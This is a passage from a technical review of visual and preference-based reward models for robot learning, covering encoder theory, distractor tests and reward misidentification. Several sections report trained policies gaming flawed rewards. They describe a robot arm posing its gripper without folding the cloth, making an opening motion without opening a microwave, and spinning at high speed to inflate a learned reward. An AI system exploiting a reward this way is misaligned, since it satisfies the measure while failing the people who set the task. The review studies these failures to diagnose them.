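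Misra and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid-navigation game and two scenarios of the first-person shooter ViZDoom. They overlaid ten coloured diamonds that started at random places in each episode and then moved along fixed paths. The time-contrastive encoder's frozen embedding became useless for learning the games, and images reconstructed from it tended to show the diamonds and miss the agent's surroundings. Forward prediction still supported learning, though much less well in the grid game, and it got worse as the diamonds grew larger or more numerous. When the diamonds instead jumped at random in every frame of the grid game, forward prediction lost only a little. Noise does the most harm when it is predictable, just as steady sunlight harms VIP more than flicker does.

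### The worst case for any method that learns from video

The two-bit tie concerns one loss, but Misra and colleagues also prove a theorem about every method that learns a compact encoder from video without action labels. The theorem holds even under four favorable conditions: the videos cover every state that a robot could reach, each with at least some fixed probability; the demonstrators never act on the noise; any two different states lead to measurably different futures; and a learner with access to the actions could solve the task with a reasonable amount of experience.

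Let ε be the shortfall in reward that one is willing to accept, and suppose that the encoder sorts images into at most

2^{1/(4ε) − 1}

categories and that the robot sees the world only through these categories. Then for any such encoder-training method and any reinforcement learning algorithm there is some world in which the robot falls short of the best policy by more than ε. The amount of video does not matter, nor does the amount of practice. For ε = 0.05 the limit is 16 categories. For ε = 0.01 it is about 16.8 million, although a single bit is all that matters in the worlds the proof uses.

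The proof uses d switches, each on or off, and d possible worlds. In world i, the robot controls switch i, and only that switch earns reward. Each of the other switches changes by chance with probability p. The demonstrator picks actions at random, in proportions that make the controlled switch change with probability p too. All d worlds then produce the same distribution of videos, so it is impossible to tell from the videos which switch matters. An encoder that works in every world therefore has to keep the states of all d switches, which have 2^d combinations.

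Action labels would let an encoder tell the switches apart, because only one switch responds to the action. Misra and colleagues tested ACRO, an encoder that learns to predict the action from a pair of images, and it performed best on all their tasks. This approach would only partly solve the problem for rewards, because the robot's own arm responds to the action more reliably than anything else in view. An encoder trained this way would keep information about the arm whether or not the drawer had moved.

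### From toy worlds to thousands of hours of video

Neither result is about R3M, VIP or LIV. Misra and colleagues tested small networks on games, where the policy received the game's true reward and used the embedding only to observe the scene. Their contrastive loss is closest to R3M's, since both draw negatives from other videos. TCN draws negatives from the same video, and VIP has no explicit negatives.

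The reasoning behind the tie applies beyond the example, though. If two features change in the same way in every video, a loss that depends only on how the embedding changes over time cannot distinguish them. Something else must separate them, such as a second camera view that shows only one of them, a caption that mentions only one, or a difference in how much of the image each explains.

Large, varied video collections also help an encoder separate useful features from distractors, because most distractors appear in only a few clips. The diamonds used by Misra and colleagues drift through every noisy video, but a particular patch of sunlight appears in very few Ego4D clips, and an encoder of limited size will usually gain more from features that help across thousands of them. Misra and colleagues make a similar point about crowded backgrounds. Memorising everyone in the scene could overwhelm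 the encoder's capacity, so modelling the agent may be an easier way to predict what comes next. They suggest that learning from video might succeed in this case, but leave the formal analysis for later. By the same logic, variety gives little protection against distractors that recur in nearly every clip, such as hands and head movements, which, like the robot's arm, aren't exogenous noise.

The encoder's size also matters. An embedding of 25 numbers can hold the states of 25 on–off switches, even though the theorem counts 16.8 million categories. A large encoder can therefore avoid the theorem's limit by keeping everything. That may be good enough for a policy, which can learn which numbers to use, but a goal-distance reward uses them all. Suppose only one of the 25 switches matters, each mismatched switch contributes a difference of 1 at right angles to the rest, and 12 of the 24 irrelevant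 switches differ from the goal image. Setting the important switch correctly reduces the distance from √13 to √12, so the robot's reward for finishing the task is 0.14, compared with 1 for an encoder that kept only that switch.

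## What tests of these rewards have found

A goal-distance reward uses every number in the embedding, so a robot can raise it by matching the goal image without completing the task. This has happened on a real robot with VIP. But most tests only measure whether the robot learned the task, and a failure to learn has several possible causes. The reward may change with a distractor, or fail to change with something relevant. The encoder may also transfer poorly from human to robot video, giving erratic distances when a metal gripper appears where the training videos showed hands. To distinguish these causes, an experimenter has to change one thing and keep the rest of the scene fixed.

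Every study in this section also introduces its own reward and uses older ones as baselines. The authors chose the tasks and settings, and had more reason to tune their own method than the baselines.

### Real robots trained with VIP

In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, Verghese and Atkeson (2026) trained a robot arm to open a microwave, fold a cloth corner to corner, and wipe coffee grounds off a counter. For each task, they recorded ten remote-controlled demonstrations and trained a starting policy to imitate them. The robot then practised for 100 episodes, which took an hour to an hour and a half, and used one of two rewards to learn corrections to the starting policy. Verghese and Atkeson ran this practice three times for each reward and task, and tested each final policy 20 times.

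One of the rewards was VIP's, which they computed from a fixed camera behind the robot's shoulder. The other was their own motion prediction reward. It relies on a network that learns from human videos of the same task how points on the relevant object will move next. If Δp̂ is the predicted movement of a point and Δp the movement that the camera records, the point contributes

max( cos(Δp̂, Δp), 0 )

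The robot earns reward when the microwave door moves the way doors move in the videos. If the door stays still, it earns nothing.

| Task | Starting policy | After practice with VIP | VIP's three runs, successes out of 20 | After practice with motion prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave | 45% | 23.3% | 12, 2, 0 | 76.7% |
| Fold cloth | 45% | 8.3% | 5, 0, 0 | 73.3% |
| Wipe counter | 40% | 21.7% | 6, 5, 2 | 56.7% |

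Verghese and Atkeson report averages and standard deviations rather than the scores of individual runs. Only one set of three scores, each out of 20, fits each average and its standard deviation, and the fourth column lists that set.

Practice with VIP's reward made the robot worse on average at all three tasks. Eight of the nine runs ended with a policy worse than the starting one, and three of those eight ended with no successes. The other run, on the microwave task, ended with a better policy. The counter-wiping result is the weakest evidence because the starting policy there was very sensitive to how the experimenters reset the scene, and training was unstable with both rewards.

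In a cloth-folding task, the robot was supposed to grasp one corner, carry it to the opposite corner and put it down, so the goal image showed the gripper above the two stacked corners. In one VIP run, the robot learned to move its gripper straight to the opposite corner and stop there, without grasping the first. Verghese and Atkeson conclude that the reward responded mainly to the robot's position and failed to capture the folded cloth.

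The two-part distance from earlier shows how this could happen. Suppose the arm's pose contributes 4 to the difference from the goal image and the unfolded cloth contributes 1, at right angles. The starting distance is √17 ≈ 4.12. Moving the gripper directly to its final pose cuts the distance to 1, which is 76% of the possible improvement, without moving the cloth. Doing the task properly could lower the reward at first. If reaching for the first corner raises the arm's part from 4 to 5, the distance grows to 5.10 before the fold begins.

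This run is the best evidence so far that the robot's own arm can mislead a VIP reward. It doesn't settle whether VIP's embedding responds too strongly to the arm or too weakly to the cloth, because only the ratio between the two affects which behaviour earns more reward. A goal image without the arm would have helped. The arm in the image would have been the problem if the robot had then folded the cloth, while the encoder would have been the more likely cause if the robot had still ignored it.

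VIP made a similar error on the microwave task. In one failed episode, the gripper missed the handle, but the robot pulled back anyway, as if opening the door. VIP still gave this episode some positive reward, while the motion prediction reward gave it none. The value function learned from VIP's rewards did not reflect the failure either. Verghese and Atkeson think this is why success rates in the VIP runs rose for a while and then fell again: a robot can collect part of the reward by making the opening motion without opening the door. They plotted only one successful and one failed episode, so it is unclear how often VIP makes this mistake.

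Poor transfer from human to robot video may also have contributed. VIP's embedding covers the whole image, including a robot arm unlike any in its training videos. Verghese and Atkeson's own network also learned from human videos, but its reward follows only points on the object, and a microwave door looks much the same whether a person or a robot opens it.

The simulated experiments suggest that an unfamiliar arm doesn't always ruin the reward. In FrankaKitchen, Verghese and Atkeson trained eight robots per reward from different random starting points, for 300,000 steps each. VIP did about as well as both their own reward and a hand-written one on the cabinet task, but worse than both on the microwave task. Across 50 successful microwave demonstrations, VIP's reward was biased in certain states, which led learning into dead ends. Even so, VIP worked better than RoboReward, a vision-language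 model with eight billion parameters that scores a video of an attempt from 1 to 5.

The real robot practiced for about 15,000 steps, a twentieth of the amount used in simulation. Verghese and Atkeson argue that more practice lets a robot escape the dead ends in VIP's reward. The low success rates on hardware therefore apply to limited practice, which is usual for real robots, and may not hold for longer training.

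The comparison also gave Verghese and Atkeson's method an advantage over VIP. VIP is a single general model that receives only a goal image. Verghese and Atkeson trained a separate network for every task and used other software to pick out the relevant objects, which removed most distractors in advance. When they took the object masks away and had the network predict the movement of every point in the scene, the reward became noisier and the simulated robot learned the microwave task more slowly. This is close to a distractor test, but it tests their reward rather than VIP. Without the masks, they also could not correct for camera movement in the human videos, so the effect isn't due only to irrelevant objects.

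### R3M and VIP on near misses

A reward that tracks the task should separate a success from a near miss, and Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a set of robot demonstrations around this idea in *PROGRESSOR*. Their reward model, also called PROGRESSOR, uses the first, current and goal images to estimate how far along the task is. They compared it with R3M and VIP on four real tasks: opening a drawer, closing it, pushing a block to a cup, and picking up a cup and placing it. Each task had 40 demonstrations, half of them failures. In the failed drawer runs the gripper missed by a few centimetres, and in the failed block runs the robot stopped halfway.

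For drawer opening, Ayalew and colleagues plotted each model's average reward over the correct and the failed demonstrations. The demonstrations last 400 steps, and the failed ones start to deviate from the goal at around step 125. After that, PROGRESSOR's two curves moved clearly further apart than those of R3M or VIP.

They then trained policies on all 40 demonstrations using reward-weighted regression, the method Ma and colleagues had used with VIP on a real robot, and gave each policy 20 attempts. The policies that used R3M and VIP had moderate success at closing the drawer and did much worse at pushing the block and at picking and placing the cup. The policies that used PROGRESSOR did better on all four tasks.

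In this comparison, R3M and VIP were trained on Ego4D and PROGRESSOR on EpicKitchen, so the choice of videos might have explained the gap. In the published version of the paper, Ayalew and colleagues retrained R3M and VIP on the same 1.29 million EpicKitchen frames that PROGRESSOR used. PROGRESSOR still did better on average, and it separated correct from failed block-pushing runs more clearly from around step 55. The original R3M and VIP were trained on far more video, 4.3 million Ego4D frames, so this result is weaker evidence about the encoders as people normally use them.

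These tests mainly indicate that R3M and VIP respond too weakly to relevant changes. Ayalew and colleagues' correct and failed demonstrations differed in the position of the drawer, block or cup, and slightly in the path of the arm, but not in background, camera or lighting. However, an embedding that is more sensitive to the arm than to the drawer would produce the same result, and one that handles robot images badly in general might too.

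The policy results may also reflect how the learner used the rewards. It weighted each recorded step by

exp(0.1 · r̂)

where r̂ is the reward. For PROGRESSOR, r̂ is the estimated progress, which runs from about 0 at the start of a task to 1 at the goal, so the last steps get about 11% more weight than the first. For R3M and VIP, r̂ is the change in distance from one frame to the next, which is usually much smaller. If the distance fell by 10 over 400 frames, the average change would be 0.025 and the average weight 1.0025. The learner would then treat good and bad steps almost alike, however well the encoder told them apart. The actual effect depends on the scale of each embedding. It has no bearing on the reward curves, which are therefore the better evidence about the encoders.

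Ayalew and colleagues also tested TCN as a reward on six simulated tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark of tabletop robot manipulation. They gave each method 100 expert runs per task and trained policies for 1.5 million steps with each of five random seeds. The TCN reward failed on all six tasks. The expert runs came from the same simulated robot, so human-to-robot transfer can't be the reason. Ayalew and colleagues attribute the failure to the gap between expert runs and the clumsy behaviour of a robot that is still learning, because TCN was given no examples of that behaviour.

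That explanation is probably incomplete, because one version of PROGRESSOR also trained only on expert runs and still beat every baseline on two of the six tasks, drawer opening and reaching. Something about TCN's objective or its distance must have contributed on those two tasks. Distractors are one possible cause, but the experiment did not vary them.

### A cloth-folding score for VIP

*RARM* also compares success and failure for VIP, again with cloth folding. RARM estimates progress by matching short clips of the robot to clips from one reference demonstration, and withholds reward when the match is too uncertain. The paper scored one successful and one failed folding run with every model, adding 1 whenever the estimated progress exceeded its previous maximum. It then divided the failed run's total by the successful run's.

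| Reward model | Failed run's total divided by successful run's |
|---|---|
| RARM | 0.50 |
| VIP | 0.82 |
| RoboDopamine | 0.84 |
| RoboMeter | 0.88 |
| GVL | 0.97 |
| RARM without its confidence check | 1.89 |

VIP did slightly better than RoboDopamine, RoboMeter and GVL, which are larger vision-language models that estimate progress. RARM led because of its confidence check. Without the check, the failed run scored almost twice as much as the successful one. VIP had no such check, and adding one might improve its score, but this would first require a measure of VIP's uncertainty.

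The figure of 0.82 compares how many times progress reached a new high in each run and ignores by how much, so it doesn't mean that VIP's reward for the failure was 82% of its reward for the success. A failed run that crept forward in 41 tiny steps would score 0.82 against a successful run that finished the task in 50 large ones. This way of scoring favours rewards that move in a few clear jumps and penalises smooth ones, and smoothness was one of VIP's selling points. The result comes from a single pair of runs, so it adds only a little to the evidence that VIP separates failure from success poorly, and it doesn't show what in the image VIP was responding to.

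### LIV in Meta-World

*MARVL* used LIV as a baseline on eight Meta-World tasks, with five random seeds each. The robot received a reward for success plus a weighted score from LIV. Its policy took the simulator's true state as input, not the camera image, so anything irrelevant in the image could affect learning only through the reward. Robots trained with MARVL's reward learned faster and succeeded more often than those trained with LIV's.

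MARVL, however, fine-tuned its encoder on 500 Meta-World images and split the tasks into stages, each with a separate goal. The LIV experiments did not vary any distractor, so their lower success rates could come from poor transfer to simulated robot images, a weak response to small object movements, or the lack of stages.

The paper also plots the LIV reward along a perfect run of a button-pressing task. The reward fluctuated and stayed below zero throughout, which the paper interprets as a persistent mismatch between images and text. The fluctuations are a problem because the reward should rise as the robot approaches the button, but the negative values are not necessarily a problem. Verghese and Atkeson subtracted 1 from their own reward to keep it from being positive, after finding that the robot otherwise delayed finishing the task. Finishing ended the episode, so the robot kept handling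 the objects to collect more reward.

### The missing test of R3M, VIP and LIV

None of these experiments changed only the background, lighting, camera or clutter and then measured the effect on a reward from R3M, VIP or LIV. Tian and colleagues' R3M results, covered in a later section, compare rewards with a person's preferences. For VIP, the cloth-folding run comes closest to such a test, but its distractor is the arm, which is partly relevant to the task.

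An experimenter could test distractor sensitivity directly, without training a robot, by altering the background or lighting in a recording and recomputing the reward with the same frozen encoder. The results could depend heavily on whether the goal image changes too. If the camera moves in both the recording and the goal image, much of the change may cancel in the distance between their embeddings. If only the recording changes, as when somebody bumps the camera after photographing the goal, the mismatch remains. To judge whether the change in reward is large, the experimenter would need to compare it with the change from a real movement, such as moving the drawer a few centimetres.

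Researchers have run tests of this kind on other reward models. Most of these models don't measure the distance to a goal embedding, so the size of the effect may not carry over to R3M, VIP or LIV.

### The same run from another camera

*Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* introduces DiTaR, a reward model that tries to separate the task from the rest of the image in two stages. A network first reconstructs the later part of a short clip from its beginning, the written instruction and a small code. Because the instruction already describes the task, the code should mostly hold other things, such as appearance. The researchers then freeze this part, remove the instruction from the input of the network that reconstructs the clip, and train a second code to supply the missing information. The reward uses only the second code and rises when the robot's recent movement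 fits what usually happens in that task better than it did a few frames earlier.

The paper compares DiTaR with three earlier models. ReWiND estimates task progress from video and an instruction. VIPER bases its reward on the probability that a video-prediction model assigns to what the robot does, and Diffusion Reward bases its reward on the uncertainty of a video-generating model.

In ManiSkill, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the researchers rendered the same runs from a second camera. The robot and the objects did the same thing in both views, so any change in reward could only be a response to the camera view, which served as the distractor. The overall reward changed by 3.2% for DiTaR and by 18.5% for ReWiND. In one run of a block-pushing task, it changed by 0.4% for DiTaR and by 29.0% for ReWiND.

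Another test simulated a camera turning sideways by 4 to 32 degrees. ReWiND's reward changed 3.8 times as much as DiTaR's at 4 degrees, 10.7 times at 24 degrees and 6.6 times at 32. DiTaR's reward changed less than ReWiND's in 82% of the videos at 4 degrees and in all of them at 24 and 32.

Further tests used expert videos from Meta-World and a real robot. Some tests altered only the videos' appearance. Others shuffled nearby frames, which leaves each image intact but breaks the order of events.

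| Change to the video | DiTaR | ReWiND | VIPER | Diffusion Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera moved, Meta-World | 24.3% | 59.5% | 44.6% | 42.8% |
| Camera turned 8°, Meta-World | 28.3% | 55.0% | 40.9% | 44.7% |
| Strong lighting change, Meta-World | 19.4% | 30.1% | 49.7% | 39.3% |
| Camera moved, real robot | 4.2% | 60.8% | 10.2% | 32.3% |
| Camera turned 8°, real robot | 4.3% | 30.0% | 16.1% | 34.7% |
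| Strong lighting change, real robot | 1.6% | 10.2% | 29.5% | 21.0% |
| Nearby frames shuffled, Meta-World | −22.2% | +0.1% | −10.2% | −0.6% |
| Nearby frames shuffled, real robot | −3.2% | +0.2% | −10.0% | +0.1% |

The first six rows give the absolute size of the change, which should be small for a good reward. The last two rows give the signed change, which should be negative for a good reward. A later section discusses the flaws of percentage change as a measure.

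ReWiND shows both kinds of failure. Moving the camera changed its Meta-World reward by 59.5%, while shuffling nearby frames changed it by only 0.1%. Diffusion Reward shows the same pattern. DiTaR was the most stable model under every visual change, but moving the camera still changed its reward slightly more than shuffling the frames did, both in Meta-World and on the real-robot videos.

DiTaR's training videos may account for part of its lead. About 95% came from three large collections of real-robot video with different robots and camera positions. The other three models learned from expert videos of the Meta-World or ManiSkill tasks, which are much less varied. The training mix could also explain why DiTaR was much steadier on real-robot videos than in Meta-World, which supplied only 2.5% of its training data. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of DiTaR's robustness comes from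 splitting the code in two.

The paper's most striking figures come from a 1.25-times camera zoom on a single button-pressing video. The average reward changed by 314.1% for VIPER, 42.2% for ReWiND, 33.5% for Diffusion Reward and 1.4% for DiTaR. A reward that shifts this much can still be useful for training with a fixed camera. Robots trained with VIPER succeeded on 39.9% of Meta-World attempts, compared with 13.1% for Diffusion Reward, which shifted far less under the zoom.

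### Switching viewpoints during a run

*MARVL* reports a harsher test, in which the camera switched every five steps. The raw vision-language reward swung drastically, while the reward from MARVL's own fine-tuned encoder stayed consistent and followed the task. The paper shows this as curves, without summary numbers. The task was unchanged, as with DiTaR's second camera, so the swings are a response to a distractor.

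The raw encoder's embeddings suggest the cause. The researchers used CLIP to embed images of five Meta-World tasks from three viewpoints, then plotted the embeddings so that similar ones lay near each other. The images grouped by viewpoint, not by task. Images of two different tasks from the same camera could have more similar embeddings than images of one task from two cameras.

To correct this, the researchers trained one encoder for the scene and another for the viewpoint. A third network then had to rebuild an image using the scene code from a picture of the same scene at a different camera angle and the viewpoint code from a picture of a different scene at the same angle. This works only if the scene code contains the arm and objects and the viewpoint code contains the camera angle. After training, the map grouped images by task. Multi-view TCN also learns what two camera views have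 in common, but here the simulator can supply as many camera positions as the researchers want.

Ma and colleagues trained LIV starting from CLIP's weights, so it could have inherited CLIP's sensitivity to viewpoint. But it could have lost some of that sensitivity while training on EpicKitchen, where the camera moves constantly with the wearer's head. *MARVL* does not report the viewpoint-switching test for LIV, so neither possibility has direct support.

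### Glare, tint, occlusion and perspective

RARM's progress estimates stayed steady under the four changes described in the first section, which is evidence that it resists such distractors. But the estimates come from a single run, and because that run succeeded, they can't show whether RARM would also have detected a failure.

RARM's training encourages it to ignore some changes in framing and colour. The model learns to represent clips from the same part of a video similarly, even though the researchers crop and recolour each clip separately. R3M uses a shared crop, so its encoder has no such reason to ignore framing. This suggests that R3M should cope less well than RARM with a shifted camera.

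RARM's confidence check withholds the reward when a match is uncertain, so heavy glare would be more likely to delay the reward than to produce a false one. A goal-distance reward has no comparable safeguard and returns a number for every image, including images unlike anything in the encoder's training data.

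## How preference rankings retrain an encoder, and when distractors survive

None of the self-supervised losses depends on what a person wants, but a person can supply that information by comparing videos. In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) used such comparisons to retrain a pretrained encoder, a method they called Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL). The comparisons change only the encoder, and the reward then comes from a fixed formula that matches the robot's video to one the person likes.

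This division is meant to save human effort. When Tian and colleagues extended RAPL to real robots, collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day.

### Ranking videos in threes

A person watches three robot videos and ranks them. Call the best video i, the second-best j and the worst k. Video i becomes the anchor, and training adjusts the encoder so that j lies closer to the anchor than k does. With d for the distance between two videos, the model gives this ranking the probability

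P = e^{−d(i, j)} / ( e^{−d(i, j)} + e^{−d(i, k)} )

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with negative distance in place of total reward. If d(i, j) is 1 and d(i, k) is 3, P is 0.88. Training raises P across all ranked triplets.

In simulation, Tian and colleagues used 150 triplets. A program, rather than a person, ranked the videos by their ground-truth reward, so the rankings contained no mistakes. The pool of videos covered low, middling and high rewards about equally. For the later hardware tests, a real user supplied 20 rankings per task.

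The encoder was ResNet-18, a fairly small image network pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. Tian and colleagues replaced its classification layer with a 32-output linear layer and trained only that layer.

### Optimal transport

RAPL uses optimal transport to measure the distance between whole videos. Each of a video's T frames has a weight of 1/T, and c is the cost of matching one frame to another, such as the cosine distance between their embeddings. A transport plan μ is a table that shows how much of each robot frame's weight goes to each frame of the other video. Each row and column must sum to 1/T, so every frame in both videos is matched. The optimal plan μ* has the lowest total cost, and that cost is the distance d.

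Suppose both videos have two frames. Matching the robot's first frame costs 1 with the expert's first frame and 5 with the expert's second. Matching the robot's second frame costs 4 with the expert's first frame and 2 with the expert's second. Matching the frames in order has an average cost of (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, while the crossed plan has an average cost of (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5. The distance is the lower of the two averages, 1.5.

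Each robot frame's reward is minus its share of that cost:

r(o_t) = −Σ_{t′} c(φ(o_t), φ(o⁺_{t′})) · μ*_{t,t′}

where o⁺ is the expert video. In the example, the two frames earn −0.5 and −1.0. Tian and colleagues kept ten expert videos and matched each robot video to the closest of them. They also added a term that spreads the plan out slightly, because the exact plan takes too long to compute. The 2024 paper prints d with an extra minus sign, which would reverse the effect of every ranking.

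Every frame affects this reward, so it can penalise a detour through an off-limits zone that a sum of goal-distance rewards would miss. However, the formula doesn't use the order of the frames, so a video is the same distance from the expert's whether it is played forwards or backwards.

In practice the plan often recovers the order anyway. When Tian and colleagues compared an expert video with a preferred one, RAPL's plan peaked along the diagonal, meaning it matched frames from the same stage of the task. The plan was nearly uniform for a disliked video. The plans were diffuse for both videos with a TCC encoder and with one trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

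Optimal transport also tolerates some distractors without any retraining. If a different wallpaper adds the same amount c₀ to every matching cost, the total cost of every plan rises by c₀, so the optimal plan stays the same. The robot's total reward falls by c₀ for every attempt. A distractor that changes during the video adds more to some costs than to others, so it can alter both the plan and how the reward ranks the robot's attempts.

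### What one ranking does to a distractor

Suppose each video has one frame, and its embedding has two numbers, one for the gap between two blocks and one for their colour. The person wants the blocks together and doesn't care about colour. The encoder multiplies the two numbers by weights w and v, which both start at 1, and the cost function is the squared distance.

The preferred video differs from the anchor by 1 in block spacing and by 2 in colour. The disliked video differs from the anchor by 2 in spacing and has the same colour. The squared distances are 1 + 4 = 5 and 4 + 0 = 4, so the encoder places the disliked video closer to the anchor, and P is only 0.27.

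Training moves each weight in the direction that raises log P. For the spacing weight the slope is +4.39, and for the colour weight it is −5.85. A step of 0.05 times the slope changes the weights to 1.22 and 0.71. The distances become 3.5 and 5.9, and P rises to 0.92. The reward changes too, because it uses the same embedding. A colour difference of 2 now lowers it by 2.0 instead of 4, and a spacing difference of 2 lowers it by 5.9 instead of 4.

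The result depends on how colour varied in the three videos. The table keeps the spacing fixed and changes only the colours.

| Colour in the ranked videos | P before training | Slope for the spacing weight | Slope for the colour weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the preferred video differs from the anchor | 0.27 | +4.39 | −5.85 |
| Only the disliked video differs from the anchor | 0.999 | +0.005 | +0.007 |
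| Same in all three | 0.95 | +0.28 | 0 |

If colours vary at random, triplets in which only the preferred video differs in colour will be about as common as triplets in which only the disliked one does. The encoder gets the first kind wrong and the second kind right, and mistakes produce much larger gradients. Random variation therefore lowers the colour weight on average, which is how rankings remove a distractor.

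Rankings fail if the colour goes with the preference. When the preferred video always shares the anchor's colour and the disliked one never does, every triplet raises the colour weight. Colour also explains the rankings so well that the spacing weight hardly changes. (With cosine distance, which can't exceed 2, P never goes above 0.88, so the slopes would stay larger, but colour would still gain.)

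Rankings also fail to remove sensitivity to the colour if it never varies, because the gradient for its weight is then zero. If every ranked video shows the same bench under the same lamp, the pretrained features and the layer's starting weights determine how the encoder responds to a different lamp.

Tian and colleagues tested RAPL on one change of this kind. They trained the encoder on rankings of Franka arm videos only, then used it to reward a Kuka arm, with Franka videos still serving as the expert demonstrations. The reward matched the person's reward somewhat less closely but remained useful for training. The Kuka's different appearance may have added roughly the same transport cost to every frame, which would leave the optimal transport plan unchanged. The experiment doesn't show that RAPL would also work with moving shadows.

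More labels help only if they contain new information. On hardware, Tian and colleagues used the reward learned from 20 human rankings to produce 200 synthetic rankings, then trained the robot's policy on those. Any distractor that still affected the reward would also have affected the synthetic rankings.

### Direct reward models

Rankings are more commonly used to train a reward model directly, which requires neither a distance measure nor expert video. Tian and colleagues trained such a model on the same 150 triplets, again using ResNet-18 with a trainable final layer. It was competitive with RAPL in the toy environment X-Magical but performed much worse than RAPL with a simulated robot arm.

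The comparison slightly favours RAPL, whose reward also uses the ten expert videos. RAPL also benefits from a reward that peaks at zero, when the robot's frames match the expert's. Anything the two videos share tends to cancel, and the robot gains nothing by exaggerating a feature beyond what the expert did. A direct model's reward has no such ceiling, so if it rises with some feature, the robot may be able to keep earning more by increasing that feature.

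Tian and colleagues examined attention maps to find the cause of the gap. The earlier finding that the direct model's embedding drew on the arm and background also came from these maps. After 150 rankings, RAPL's maps were brightest at the objects, the point of contact and the goal region, and dimmer at the arm. The same pattern appeared when the encoders received images of the Kuka.

The brightness of each patch in these maps is the average of the numbers in that patch's contribution to the embedding, which can be computed exactly. ResNet-18 computes a list of features for each patch of the image and averages the lists, and the linear layer turns that average into an embedding. Applying the linear layer to each patch before averaging gives the same result, so the embedding is the average of one contribution per patch. The maps are therefore good evidence that, in the images shown, the direct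 model's embedding included contributions from patches showing the arm and background.

They cannot prove that the reward depends on the background. A bright patch may contribute the same amount in every frame, and in RAPL that amount could largely cancel out in the comparison with the expert video. Each patch's features at this stage of the network also draw on a wide area of the image, so a patch of table may carry information about the block beside it.

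A dark patch also doesn't prove that the encoder ignores what is there. A contribution of (3, −3) has a length of 4.2 but averages to 0, so it looks darker than a contribution of (1, 1), whose length is only 1.4. Tian and colleagues show only two snapshots for each model and arm.

### Accurate rewards that train bad behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022), a different group from Tian's, tested whether direct reward models pick up distractors even with plentiful data. Their three main simulated tasks were Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm brings its fingertip to a target; Feeding, in which a robot brings food on a spoon to a person's mouth; and Itch Scratching, in which a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

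Tien and colleagues gave their reward models measurements such as joint angles and distances, with no camera images, so a poor visual encoder can't explain the results. They generated 324 attempts per task by mixing random actions into an expert's behaviour, then compared every pair, which gave 52,326 comparisons, almost 350 times as many as RAPL's 150 triplets. The labels always matched the ground-truth reward. They then trained some robots for a million steps on the learned reward, and others on the ground-truth reward.

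| Task | Unseen comparisons the model got right | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on ground-truth reward | Learned reward of the first robot | Learned reward of the second robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that the robots with poor success rates earned more of the learned reward than the competent ones did. The reward itself was therefore wrong, and failed training doesn't explain the results. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, where the model does well on unseen comparisons but a robot that maximises its reward does badly.

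In Reacher, the robot folded its arm and spun at high speed. The ground-truth reward depends only on the distance between fingertip and target and the torque on the joints, so joint angles, joint velocities and the target's coordinates are distractors. In the training data, high velocity went with high reward slightly more often than not, and the learned reward rose slightly with velocity. This small error hardly mattered at moderate velocities, but once the robot could choose its own actions, it reached speeds that the comparisons had barely covered, where the error dominated the reward.

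Removing all the distractors from the input drastically improved performance on Reacher, and performance fell almost linearly with the number of distractors left in. Increasing the number of preference comparisons from 780 to 52,326 helped much less, raising success only from 4.0% to 10.0%.

The other tasks show that distractors are only part of the problem. In Feeding, removing them didn't help, because the model had learned the wrong relationship between the reward and a measurement that does matter. Nearly all the training attempts approached the mouth from the front, so the reward rose as the spoon moved towards the face and kept rising behind the person's head. In Itch Scratching, the robot still failed after Tien and colleagues removed the distractors, enlarged the dataset and gave the model every relevant measurement. It did much better once they added a ready-made feature indicating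 whether the robot had just scratched properly.

Results were more encouraging in HalfCheetah, where a simulated animal learns to run. The reward models trained on the two larger datasets roughly agreed with the ground truth. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the task's simplicity, since the reward depends essentially on forward speed.

None of these experiments used an optimal transport reward. RAPL's would make the spinning trick harder if its encoder registers the difference between a spinning arm and an expert's video. But the gap between accuracy and behaviour matters when testing any learned reward, including RAPL's. A high Spearman correlation on existing videos doesn't show what a robot will do when it seeks out images that aren't in those videos. Training a policy on the reward, as Tian and colleagues also did, is a stronger test.

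### Adding reasons to choices

A person's choice between two videos doesn't reveal what they liked about the one they chose. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes also asking for a short reason, such as "the cube is larger". The method, ReCouPLe, was designed for human feedback, but in the experiments a program supplied both the choices and the reasons.

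ReCouPLe turns a video into an embedding φ, and a frozen language model turns the task description into θ and the reason into ψ. The reward is the product φ·θ. The method splits φ into a part that points along ψ and a part at right angles to it, and thereby splits the reward in two:

r = r_reason + r_rest

One term of the loss requires r_reason alone to account for the choice. In the stricter version of the method, a second term penalises any difference in r_rest between the two videos. A looser version only encourages the difference in r_reason to be larger than the difference in r_rest, which suits tasks where videos differ in many legitimate ways. A third term limits r_reason's share of the total so that the rest of the reward doesn't vanish. The method resembles the remedy of measuring only along the task direction, and here the person's words supply that direction.

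A reason alone doesn't stop the encoder from relying on colour. If the larger cube is always red in a single task, placing colour along ψ could satisfy the loss just as well as placing size there. Hwang and colleagues trained on several tasks at once, with the larger cube red in some and blue in others. The reason has the same embedding in every task, so favouring red along ψ would help with picking up the larger cube, where it is red, and hurt with pushing it, where it is blue. A model without reasons can more easily learn to favour red for one task and blue for another, because each task has its own θ.

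They then swapped the colours and checked how often each model still preferred the correct video. A similar test in Meta-World varied the background colour. In one task, the preferred videos had a blue background and the others had a grey one, and in a second task the colours were reversed. All the models in the table worked from camera images. Choosing at random would give a score of 50%.

| Training | Pick, colours swapped, two tasks | Push, colours swapped, two tasks | Pick, colours swapped, four tasks | Push, background swapped | Push-Wall, background swapped |
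|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only, one task at a time | 16.7% | 61.0% | – | 23.3% | 11.3% |
| Choices only, tasks together | 16.7% | 67.3% | 53.3% | 36.7% | 22.7% |
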